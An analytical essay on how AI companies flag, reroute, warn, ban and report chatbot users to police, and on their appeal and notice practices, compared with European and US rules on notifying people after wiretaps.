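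The closer parallel is Codex, OpenAI's coding service. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it might automatically route requests with elevated cybersecurity risk from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users who thought this was a mistake could report it with a feedback command or apply to the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI does not seem to have had notices ready at launch. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a message in which OpenAI said it planned to notify people when they were rerouted.

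OpenAI's monitoring was likely to flag some exchanges by mistake. As at Anthropic and Google, a fast classifier selects which exchanges a reasoning model should check. For its system card, OpenAI tested the reasoning model on examples that experts had labelled by hand. Only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples, including borderline cases, so the shares in ordinary traffic could be very different. But the company acknowledged that it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests, and that this would sometimes block low-risk work.

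Applicants to Trusted Access verify their identity so that OpenAI will allow them more high-risk work in future. This is not really an appeal, because nobody has to decide whether the original flag was right. The programme has since grown into a set of access levels called Daybreak. OpenAI says that if an applicant fails verification and remains ineligible, its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. A security professional could therefore be flagged by mistake, apply for access as advised, and receive a second unexplained decision.

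OpenAI's notices have improved since February. Its Daybreak help page lists a message telling users that a request went to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began telling some users that their request needed additional safety checks and offering a button to retry on a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently "through this control", which covers the button but not every other form of routing.

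The newer message also gives users less information than the one it replaced. Some users of older models or apps still see that their conversations have "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", so they learn both that they were flagged and for what category of risk. The newer wording mentions only a check and a delay. It may appear because of the current request or because of a run of earlier ones, and in the second case OpenAI may temporarily check everything the user sends to certain models, whatever the subject. A user who reads the help page will learn of both possibilities but won't know which applies.

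According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the checks now also cover ChatGPT, and a notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Users can give a response a thumbs-down, but this won't immediately lift checks on the whole account. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks harmless work, users can contact support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

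### Warnings, suspensions and bans

OpenAI and Anthropic both give users a way to object to warnings and more severe measures. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance for users to change their behaviour before further restrictions. It lists common reasons for warnings, such as harmful content, attempts to get round the safety systems and spam. Users can appeal through a link in the warning email. Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy, and invites them to write in if they think it has made a mistake.

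Under OpenAI's general enforcement policy, the company "may notify you with details and reasons" when it acts against a user, and it "may reassess" the decision if the user appeals. It commits firmly only to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds.

The weak promise of notice makes little difference for bans, since people find out when they can't log in. It matters more for other measures that the policy counts as enforcement. OpenAI can stop users from sharing certain content, block some search results, or restrict access to a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that someone has built. If a GPT no longer appears in the store, its creator might attribute the drop in visitors to lack of interest.

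Anthropic gives three examples of reasons for a ban: repeatedly violating its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violating its terms of service. On its help page, it does not promise to tell banned users which reason applied or which conversation led to the ban.

### When the notice goes to a business customer

Many people use these models through somebody else's product. If the novelist writes in an app whose developer pays OpenAI for access, OpenAI's customer is the developer, and OpenAI may have no way to contact the novelist.

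OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes what happens to developers using its most capable models for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access, and the developer's software receives the error code "cyber_policy". Depending on the developer, the app might explain the code to the person typing or just report that something went wrong.

The developer also affects who loses access. If it attaches a unique identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, including users who did nothing wrong. But identifiers also let OpenAI build up a history for a person it doesn't deal with directly. A customer who needs access back before the usual seven days are up can contact support, but the page describes no separate route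 for the end user.

Anthropic's warnings to developers also depend on the level of violations across the developer's whole account. A company warned partly because of the novelist's chapters might close the novelist's account in its own app. Because that would be the company's decision, the novelist would have to argue with the company, even though only Anthropic could fully explain the flag.

Members of an organisation on Claude are better off in one respect. If Anthropic pauses the organisation for unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing see it listed when they log in and can click a button to request a review.

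### How an appeal works in practice

To appeal a ban by Anthropic, the novelist would first have to log in with the banned account, because the appeal form is available only there. The same screen offers options to delete the account and export its data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. The exported conversations could help the novelist find the likely cause of the ban and explain that the man with the rifle is a character in a thriller. Without them, the novelist might have to guess which of several hundred conversations led to the ban.

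Anthropic's Safeguards team, which also designs and runs the monitoring, then looks into the case. The help page has no mention of an outside reviewer above the team and no guarantee that a different team member will handle the appeal, though that may well happen. Anthropic has warned of longer waits than usual because of a recent launch and a rise in email.

OpenAI asks people appealing against a warning for their user and organisation numbers and any relevant context. Much of the rest of its list is meant for people whose accounts someone else may have misused: the dates of the suspected break-in, unrecognised charges, and payment card details. The novelist would have to make their case under "relevant context". OpenAI also cautions that misusing the complaints process, for instance by sending manifestly unfounded notices, may lead to action. This is a reasonable defence against spam, but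 it could deter someone who doesn't know exactly what they are accused of.

A successful appeal may not clear the user's record. OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action, and Anthropic counts overturned bans, but neither company's appeal instructions mention removing the original flag or score. The novelist could get the account back and still have a record that makes the next flag look like part of a pattern.

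Research on the wider industry suggests that these two companies are not unusual. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago examined the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Most companies explained what they prohibited but scattered the guidance across terms of service, help pages and FAQs, and few clearly explained how to appeal.

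The Reddit users generally thought the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious content. They complained about blocks on innocent work, such as historical and fantasy fiction containing violence, and about identical requests that got different results. Explanations were often too generic to show what had gone wrong, and appeals, where they existed, could be very slow. One user stopped using the tool for fear of triggering arbitrary warnings. People post on Reddit about moderation mostly when it has annoyed them, so the posts can't show how common these problems are, and they leave out users who didn't notice that anything had happened.

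Social media companies, which have had much longer to develop appeals, offer little guidance on how to handle appeals about AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing how they moderate this content, and neither explained how an appeal about it would differ from any other.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The series below combines its figures from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, with percentages calculated from its rounded numbers.

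| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

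Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the mix of cases may have changed. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason, so readers can't tell from them which explanation is right.

The 10.6% covers only bans that users appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistaken. About 11 million of the bans in the first half of 2026 drew no appeal, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of those were justified. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, the error rate for all bans would be about 0.4%. If the bans without an appeal were wrong as often as Anthropic found the appealed ones to be, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

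The people who appeal are not a random sample of flagged users. A spammer with hundreds of disposable accounts will probably open another one instead of filling in a form, so innocent people make up a larger share of those who appeal. This pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. But some innocent people will give up or switch to a competitor, and some guilty ones will appeal because they have nothing to lose, which both push the overturn rate down. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

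Anthropic also decides appeals against its own bans. If a reviewer repeats the original mistake, the case counts as a failed appeal and lowers the overturn rate. A low rate could therefore mean accurate bans or careless reviews. A rising rate may be good for users if it means reviewers have started to catch errors they used to miss.

Many of the bans may have little to do with what users wrote. Anthropic's current figures cover breaches of its terms of service and supported-region rules, as well as its usage policy. A traveller's successful appeal against a ban for being in an unsupported country doesn't show that a classifier misread a conversation. Anthropic's reports for 2024 and the first half of 2025 mentioned only the usage policy in explaining these bans. Later reports may count more kinds of ban, so the figures may not be directly comparable. An appeal in one period may also concern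 a ban from the previous period.

Despite these faults, the figures show that Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts by its own judgment, since it reversed that many bans on appeal in six months. Silent measures have no such minimum because they produce no appeals. The provider's appeal records therefore look the same as they would if those measures were never wrong.

Anthropic estimated how much traffic the original Fable 5 safeguard would affect, but not how many of the affected requests would come from people doing harmless work. To find that out, someone with access to the flagged requests would have had to check a random sample and count the mistakes.

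## When a provider reports a user to the police

A police referral can harm a user more than any other measure a provider takes without telling them. A provider can delete a chat it stored for too long or reverse a mistaken switch to another model. But once it sends a chat to the police, officers decide what happens next, and the user may first learn of the flag when officers come to arrest them.

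Cheon and colleagues divide the process into five stages. If a reviewer took the courthouse chapter for a real plan, it would go like this:

1. Conversation: the novelist asks for help with the chapter, and the company uses the text to answer.
2. Detection: software checks the text for danger and flags it.
3. Review: an employee reads it to decide whether to report the novelist.
4. Referral: the company sends the police some or all of the conversation, perhaps with account details.
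5. Later use: police, prosecutors and courts treat the text as a lead or as evidence.

Text that a user typed to get a question answered is then used to prevent harm, and possibly to punish the user. Cheon and colleagues argue that each change of purpose needs its own justification. Even if reporting a conversation was the right way to prevent a shooting, prosecuting the user for what they typed is a separate decision.

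The novelist's options after a mistaken referral depend on how far the police go. After an arrest, the novelist would learn of the accusation, get a lawyer and put the case to a judge. This process meets most of the requirements of contestability, but at great harm to the novelist. If the police only check whether the novelist owns a rifle, find nothing and close the file, they may never contact the novelist, but they could still hold a record of the novelist as a suspected gunman. If the provider later overturned its flag, it could correct its own files but not the police record.

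### What US law permits

The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, limits when companies can disclose communications they store for their users. The police generally need a warrant to get the content of those communications. But a provider may volunteer the content if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the police need the information without delay. It may disclose only what relates to the emergency.

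The Act permits these reports, including reports of violent threats, but does not require them. It also does not require the provider to tell the user. Federal law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and EU law requires some services to report suspected threats to life.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, where people write to each other, but a chatbot user writes to the company's own software. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the emergency exception only as a benchmark. If the Act applies, a provider that reports a user without an emergency needs another exception, such as the one for protecting the provider's own property. If it doesn't, users depend on the company's policies and whatever other privacy law protects them. Those policies can permit more disclosure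 than the emergency exception does. Anthropic's, for instance, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as to people.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account used for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to report it. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

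O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these decisions later that month in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found the shooter's second account only after their name became public.

The letter also said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. It could now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it apparently began before the shooting. If they were in force by the time of the shooting, OpenAI did not apply them to this account, which it had already banned.

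Cheon and colleagues point out that detection and human review had both worked, so whether OpenAI told the police depended on where it set its threshold for reporting. This case can't show where the threshold should be without knowing how many other people OpenAI banned over similar conversations who never hurt anyone, since a lower threshold would have sent their names to the police too. It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

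### Canada's response

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The Logic reported that he described the changes in OpenAI's letter as "cold comfort" to the people affected. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), Solomon asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to look again at every message the company had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

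The company can do such a review only if it has kept the flagged messages. The review could also lead OpenAI to report someone in 2026 whom a reviewer had cleared in 2025, even if that person had written nothing new. Users who never learned of the original flag would have had no chance to correct it before the report.

In April, Solomon announced that Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. These experts could catch a reviewer's mistake before a referral, but people outside the company would then also read the novelist's chapter.

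The federal government's online safety bill, C-34, which is still before Parliament, would not require chatbot providers to report users who threaten violence. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), culture minister Marc Miller invoked Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee around the end of November. Under the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Users would at least learn that the chatbot had flagged their words as dangerous, but not whether anyone had called the police.

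Providers would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for reporting users to the police, how many reports they made and to which agencies. The public version must leave out the circumstances of each report and any other details that could prejudice an investigation. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* adds that the regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

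The bill prohibits social media companies from mentioning any report to the police when they tell users about certain measures against a post. The division on chatbots contains neither this ban nor a duty to tell the user about such a report.

### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as summarised in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring picked up the statements, and a human review team read them because of their severity and reported them. Deputies arrested the woman at her home. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a diary.

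Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the charge as a second-degree felony. The court appointed a public defender and set a hearing for 2 November for her to answer the charge. A Tom's Hardware story reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) reported at least three such conversations reaching the police since August, though some may have involved other companies' chatbots.

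If the arrest report is accurate, Anthropic had strong grounds for this referral. The woman had named a target and mentioned a weapon, and a person had read the messages before the company acted. If Anthropic had stayed silent and an attack had followed, it would have faced the same criticism as OpenAI. But the woman apparently had no chance to explain herself before deputies came to her home, and the charge is for the messages themselves.

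Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats apply only if another person received the threat or could have seen it. Courts will have to decide whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify. A prosecutor might argue that they do because the provider's staff can read flagged chats. If courts accepted that argument, monitoring would help turn a private entry into a criminal threat.

### What companies publish about referrals

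To work out when a referral is justified, Cheon and colleagues started from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Because chatbots have no settled norms yet, they adopted the protective baseline that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They then compared chatbots with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages, and drew up eight criteria.

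A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive criterion is justified only if it falls under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Recommended criteria add protection, but a referral can be justified without meeting them. The table compares the criteria with the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

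| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A judgment based on facts, human review, and published deciding factors | Required | OpenAI describes the first two; no company publishes the deciding factors |
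| A recipient suited to the risk | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police referrals to risks to others |
| No more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft limits the amount, to "limited information" |
| Separate control over use for punishment | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice of the rules in advance | Required | Only OpenAI gives both its procedure and its criteria |
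| Notice to the user after a referral | Recommended | No company promises it |

The last two rows form a single criterion in the study. OpenAI does well on it partly because of how the researchers read its documents. Its April safety notice limits referrals to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but its later privacy policy still allows it to share user data with governments for other purposes, including to protect the company's rights and property. OpenAI doesn't state which document prevails. The researchers gave priority to the specific notice, but if the general policy prevails, no company limits referrals to risks to life.

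Three evaluators, all study authors, judged the companies' 27 documents. They assessed each company on seven of the eight criteria and scored the two kinds of notice separately, which made 48 judgments. They agreed unanimously on 40 in the first round. After settling which documents took priority, they reconsidered seven judgments, which brought the unanimous total to 41, or 85%, and they decided the rest by majority.

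The evaluators applied their guidelines fairly consistently, but that doesn't show the guidelines were right. They disagreed most about severity, advance notice and how much information companies hand over. All three agreed about notice after a referral for every company, so that finding is among the firmest.

The study covers only what American companies had published as of October 2026. A company could be telling users after referrals without having promised to, or following stricter rules internally. The documents were also uneven, because those of Google, Microsoft and Meta on law enforcement cover the whole company, and the researchers found none for xAI. The criteria rest on a moral judgment about how private these conversations should be, and some readers will reject that judgment.

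All the companies except xAI have a policy of telling users when a government requests their information, with exceptions. If an emergency delays that notice, Google and Meta promise to give it once the emergency is over. None of the companies extends these policies to reports it makes itself, although the police might receive the same conversation either way.

Cheon and colleagues recommend notice after a referral but don't require it, because none of the laws they used as models does. US health privacy rules come closest, since they let patients ask for a list of certain disclosures, including those made to avert a serious threat. Patients who suspect that a doctor has reported them therefore have a way to find out. The six companies' documents describe no similar process for referrals.

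### How many people OpenAI reports

OpenAI reported users to the authorities over 200 times from July to September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). For the first half of the year, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies.

The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may cover several accounts. On average, each quarter the government made about 73 requests for content, well under half the number of OpenAI's referrals, and about 14 emergency requests. OpenAI now seems to warn the police about danger far more often than they ask it for help in an emergency. Rules that cover only government requests would miss most of these contacts.

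OpenAI also made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. The law requires these reports, so we can learn little from them about how the company uses its discretion to report threats of violence.

Rijo points out that OpenAI gave the figure of 200 with no breakdown by country or agency, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no number of arrests or charges. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. For users, the most important missing number is how many referrals led the police to someone who posed no danger.

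One of those news reports concerns a farmer in Brazil who allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. According to Rijo, who relies on a news site's summary of BBC reporting, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

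If the lawyer is right, the case shows a drawback of sending the police as little as possible. Shorter extracts protect unrelated private matters, but they can leave out the context that would clear someone. A reply such as "Here is a tenser version of the courthouse scene" would show an officer that the novelist was writing fiction.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or how many were mistaken.

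### Should companies have a duty to warn?

Some people want the law to require referrals in serious cases. Cheon and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Lior for a narrow duty based on *Tarasoff* (1976), a California case. Under *Tarasoff*, a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lior suggests that AI companies could owe a similar duty, judged case by case.

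The argument for a duty to report is that the company may be the only one who knows a user plans to harm someone. The potential victim can't take precautions against a plan they haven't heard of, and banning the user may achieve nothing, because the plan can continue elsewhere. A common duty would also make reporting somewhat more consistent. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, notes in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company currently sets its own policy.

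The comparison with therapists is weaker in other ways. A therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas a chatbot company starts with an automated flag and may have only text to judge by. Therapists also owe their patients confidentiality, and *Tarasoff* made an exception to that duty. AI companies have no such professional duty, so copying only the exception would require them to report users without requiring them to keep users' secrets.

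A narrow duty might not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge. California's current rule for therapists requires a reasonably identifiable victim. If the shooter never told ChatGPT whom they meant to attack, a duty modelled on that rule might not have applied. Laidlaw told 620 CKRM, a Canadian radio station, that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. A duty broad enough to catch such cases would also cover many more people who were only talking.

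Companies would also have reason to report too much if they could be penalized for missing an attack but not for reporting an innocent user. Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". The American system for reporting child sexual abuse material gives some evidence of what might happen. A Stanford study cited by Cheon and colleagues documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. Threats would probably be harder to sort than images, since their meaning depends on who wrote them and why.

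Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low thresholds for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same logic would apply to email, text messages and files stored online. He would rather require companies to publish their standards and yearly totals, and have the government set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also opposes simply ordering companies to monitor and report private conversations, and favours regulating how they design chatbots. The public could contest a company's policy if its standards were published, but the novelist still wouldn't learn of a mistaken report.

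The deepest objection is that referrals can punish people for thoughts they confided and would never have acted on. Cheon and colleagues point out that modern criminal law does not punish thought alone. They also worry that people who fear being reported will stop seeking help. One study found that fear of coercive intervention can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government, page views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell. Neither finding is about chatbots, so the size of any similar effect on chatbot users is unknown.

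Reviewers must decide whether to report a user before anyone knows whether the user will act, and even a reasonable reviewer can be frightened by someone who never will. Cheon and colleagues would therefore normally have providers refer users to the police only for imminent threats against an identifiable target. They would make an exception for a user who has made concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, if a human reviewer confirms that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. For lesser concerns, the provider would warn the user, restrict the account or suggest counselling, and the user could see and respond to most of these measures.

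They would also require a judge's approval before a referred user could be punished for the conversation itself, borrowing from US limits on using addiction treatment records against patients. The judge could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the person had done anything beyond typing. Police could still act on a warning immediately, and prosecutors could use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. In a case like the one in Florida, deputies could go to the house that day, but prosecutors would need a judge's approval before using the chat to convict the woman of making a threat.

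## Telling people afterwards that they were watched

AI providers don't promise to tell users about a referral, even once any danger has passed. In many countries, the authorities must tell people about a wiretap at that point. Telling people afterwards keeps the surveillance secret while it runs and still gives them a chance to challenge it.

A notification law has to specify who decides when to notify people, what triggers that decision, how long officials can delay, what the notice contains and what the recipient can do next. These details matter because nearly every such law lets officials withhold notice while it would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. If nobody checks whether it still would, officials may never have to tell anyone.

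In the summer of 1968, the United States and West Germany passed wiretapping laws with opposite rules on notifying targets. The US law required judges to notify the targets of criminal wiretaps, normally within 90 days of the end of the surveillance. West Germany's G 10 Act, named after Article 10 of the constitution, barred the intelligence services from notifying targets. In December 1970, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this ban for cases in which notice would no longer jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance.

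### The German procedure in the 1970s

The European Court of Human Rights described the resulting procedure in *Klass*. If an intelligence service had tapped the novelist's telephone, it would have worked like this:

1. The tap ended within three months, unless the minister renewed it on a fresh application.
2. The minister who had ordered the tap immediately considered whether to tell the novelist, who did not have to ask.
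3. If it was too early, the minister considered the question again at regular intervals.
4. The minister submitted the decision to the G 10 Commission, an independent supervisory body, which could order the minister to notify the novelist.
5. Once notified, the novelist could ask an administrative court whether the tap had been lawful, sue for damages, or sue for the destruction or return of documents. If all of that failed, the novelist could go to the Federal Constitutional Court.

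The second step lets people learn about a tap they never suspected. The fourth keeps the minister from deciding alone whether to reveal the minister's own decision. The Commission took part in these decisions even though the Constitutional Court had not required it to.

### What the Strasbourg court requires

The judges in *Klass* also recognised that people who never learn of a tap have "little scope for recourse to the courts".

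The judges still did not require the state to notify everyone, because the dangers were lasting and a notice might expose working methods. They reasoned that withholding notice could not by itself breach Article 8, since justified surveillance depended on secrecy to be effective. They also rejected the claim under Article 13. They held that the right to an effective remedy did not require a notice that Article 8 allowed the state to withhold, so the remedy only had to be "as effective as can be" under the circumstances.

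This reasoning is most convincing when the original suspicion was right. If the authorities tapped the wrong person, telling that person would not disrupt a plot, and the main remaining reason for silence is to protect the authorities' methods. The German government seems to have recognised this. It told the court that it had never monitored any of the five applicants, even by mistake, and that it notified people it had tapped by mistake, for instance because of a mixed-up telephone number.

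In *Gabriele Weber and Cesar Richard Saravia v Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered a less targeted kind of surveillance. Germany's foreign intelligence service searched international communications for catchwords to detect dangers such as terrorist attacks and arms trafficking. Weber, a journalist who investigated the arms trade, argued that officials could refuse to notify people by citing dangers that were very unlikely to materialise.

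The court dismissed her case, partly because Germany's Constitutional Court had already tightened the rules. The statute had required no notice if the service destroyed the data within three months. Because officials might use the data before destroying it, the Constitutional Court limited this exception to data that nobody had used. It also ruled that officials must keep data for six months after notifying someone, so that a judge could still examine it.

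*Weber and Saravia* also turned a feature of German law into something closer to a general standard. The court had only noted in *Klass* that Germany notified people once it was safe to do so, but in *Weber* it said that authorities "should" notify them at that point.

A year later, in *Association for European Integration and Human Rights and Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights applied this standard to a Bulgarian law that prohibited officials from revealing surveillance, even after it had ended. One man had asked whether the authorities had obtained permission to monitor him between 1996 and 2001. They refused to tell him, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court upheld two such refusals.

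Bulgarians could still learn about surveillance from a leak, or if prosecutors used the results against them. Prosecutors seldom did so. Leaked findings from a prosecutors' inquiry, published in newspapers, showed that judges had issued more than 10,000 warrants in two years, of which fewer than 270 had produced evidence for criminal proceedings. The inquiry also found 243 cases in which the authorities had no grounds to suspect the person of a serious intentional offence.

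The court found that Bulgaria had violated Article 8, partly because of the lack of notice. Other reasons were that nobody outside the services checked how they carried out the surveillance, and that a minister who also ordered surveillance had overall control of it. Notice mattered more to the finding that Bulgaria had violated Article 13, since people who didn't know about the surveillance could not seek redress.

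*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) drew these cases together. The judges stressed that in Germany an independent authority had the power to decide whether to notify people. Russia notified nobody, and people there could request information about intercepted data only if they already knew of the interception. Strasbourg Observers (2015) noted that Russia's remedies required proof of interception, which people could not get without a notification system.

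The Zakharov judgment also allowed for states that never notify people. In an earlier case, the court had accepted Britain's system because anyone who suspected their communications had been intercepted could complain to a special tribunal without having received a notice. So under the Convention, a state that doesn't notify people must give them another effective remedy.

The European Court of Human Rights confirmed this approach on 28 April 2026 in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*. Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights group, had asked Bulgaria's security agency whether it had gathered intelligence on him or the group, and the agency refused to tell him. The court held that such a refusal does not in itself raise concerns, because secrecy may be essential to the agency's work. Bulgaria still lost, because it had no independent body that could adequately check the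 data on Kanev's behalf.

### The EU court's firmer rule

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg went further in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). The case concerned laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of whom their customers contacted, when and from where. The court held that authorities who obtain such records must notify the people affected as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation. Like the Strasbourg judges, it reasoned that people need this information to use their right to a legal remedy.

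If a state doesn't notify people that they were watched, the European Court of Human Rights looks at the whole system and may accept a good tribunal in place of notice, whereas the EU's Court of Justice made notice a condition of access to the records. But that duty falls on the authorities and does not by itself require the telephone company to tell its customers that it has handed over their records.

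### Germany and the United States today

Germany has since put time limits into its statutes. The table compares German rules for intelligence and criminal investigations with US rules for criminal wiretaps and foreign-intelligence surveillance.

| | German intelligence (G 10 Act) | German criminal wiretaps | US criminal wiretaps | US foreign intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | The end of the surveillance | The end of the surveillance | The end of the authorised period | A plan to use the material against the person in a proceeding |
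| Who can delay it | The agency for 12 months, then only with the G 10 Commission's consent | The prosecutor for 12 months, then only with a court's consent | A judge, if the government shows good cause | No delay rule; without such use, usually no notice |
| Final limit | The Commission can waive notice after five years | A court can waive notice if it will almost certainly never be safe | None in the statute | None |
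| What the person can do | Go to court | Ask a court for review within two weeks | Ask to see material, seek its exclusion from evidence, or sue | Ask the court to exclude the evidence |

The German rules have the stronger check on delay. After a year, officials need approval from the court or the Commission to stay silent, and that body decides how long the next delay can last. Under the G 10 Act, the Commission can release the agency from its duty to notify only if it unanimously finds that notice would still be harmful five years after the surveillance ended, that this will almost certainly not change, and that the agencies holding the data no longer need it.

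The American rule for criminal wiretaps sets a shorter initial deadline. The judge who authorised the tap must have a notice, called an "inventory", served on everyone named in the order, normally within 90 days. It states that a judge authorised the interception, when and for how long, and whether investigators intercepted anything. The recipient can then ask the judge for access to parts of the recordings and the paperwork, but the judge can refuse.

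Wiretaps also pick up people the order doesn't name. If the novelist rang a suspect to ask about rifles, investigators would record both. Under the US statute, the judge decides whether notifying such a caller would be in the interest of justice. In Germany, prosecutors must in principle notify everyone whose calls they monitored, but they can leave out people who were barely affected by the tap and probably wouldn't want to know. They also have to consider whether identifying an unknown caller would take too much effort or further invade that person's privacy.

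A judge can notify such callers only if prosecutors pass on their names. In *United States v. Donovan* (1977), the government left two people off the list it gave the judge, so they did not receive an inventory. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give judges enough information to decide whom to notify, but it still let the government use the recordings against the two people. The omission was apparently an oversight, and the two had learned of the recordings before trial. Someone who never faced trial would have had nothing to alert them to the same mistake.

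### Notice only when the government uses the evidence

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the US law on national-security surveillance, has that gap by design. The government generally has to notify people only if it intends to use information from the surveillance against them in a trial or other official proceeding. It has no reason to take innocent people to court, so they are less likely than guilty people to be notified. An intelligence agency could monitor the novelist for months, conclude that the man with the rifle is fictional, and never tell the novelist.

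This rule protects defendants from secret evidence, and notice does less damage once a prosecution starts because the suspect then knows about the investigation. But the rule doesn't help people whom the government harms without using the material in a proceeding, for instance by keeping a file on them or watching them more closely in future.

The government also decides whether its evidence counts as coming from the surveillance. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, allows agencies to collect communications of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans, without a warrant for each target. In 2012, the government's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that defendants would be notified if prosecutors used such material against them, but no defendant had been notified. When Section 702 information had helped investigators obtain an ordinary surveillance order, prosecutors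 had been disclosing only the surveillance under that order.

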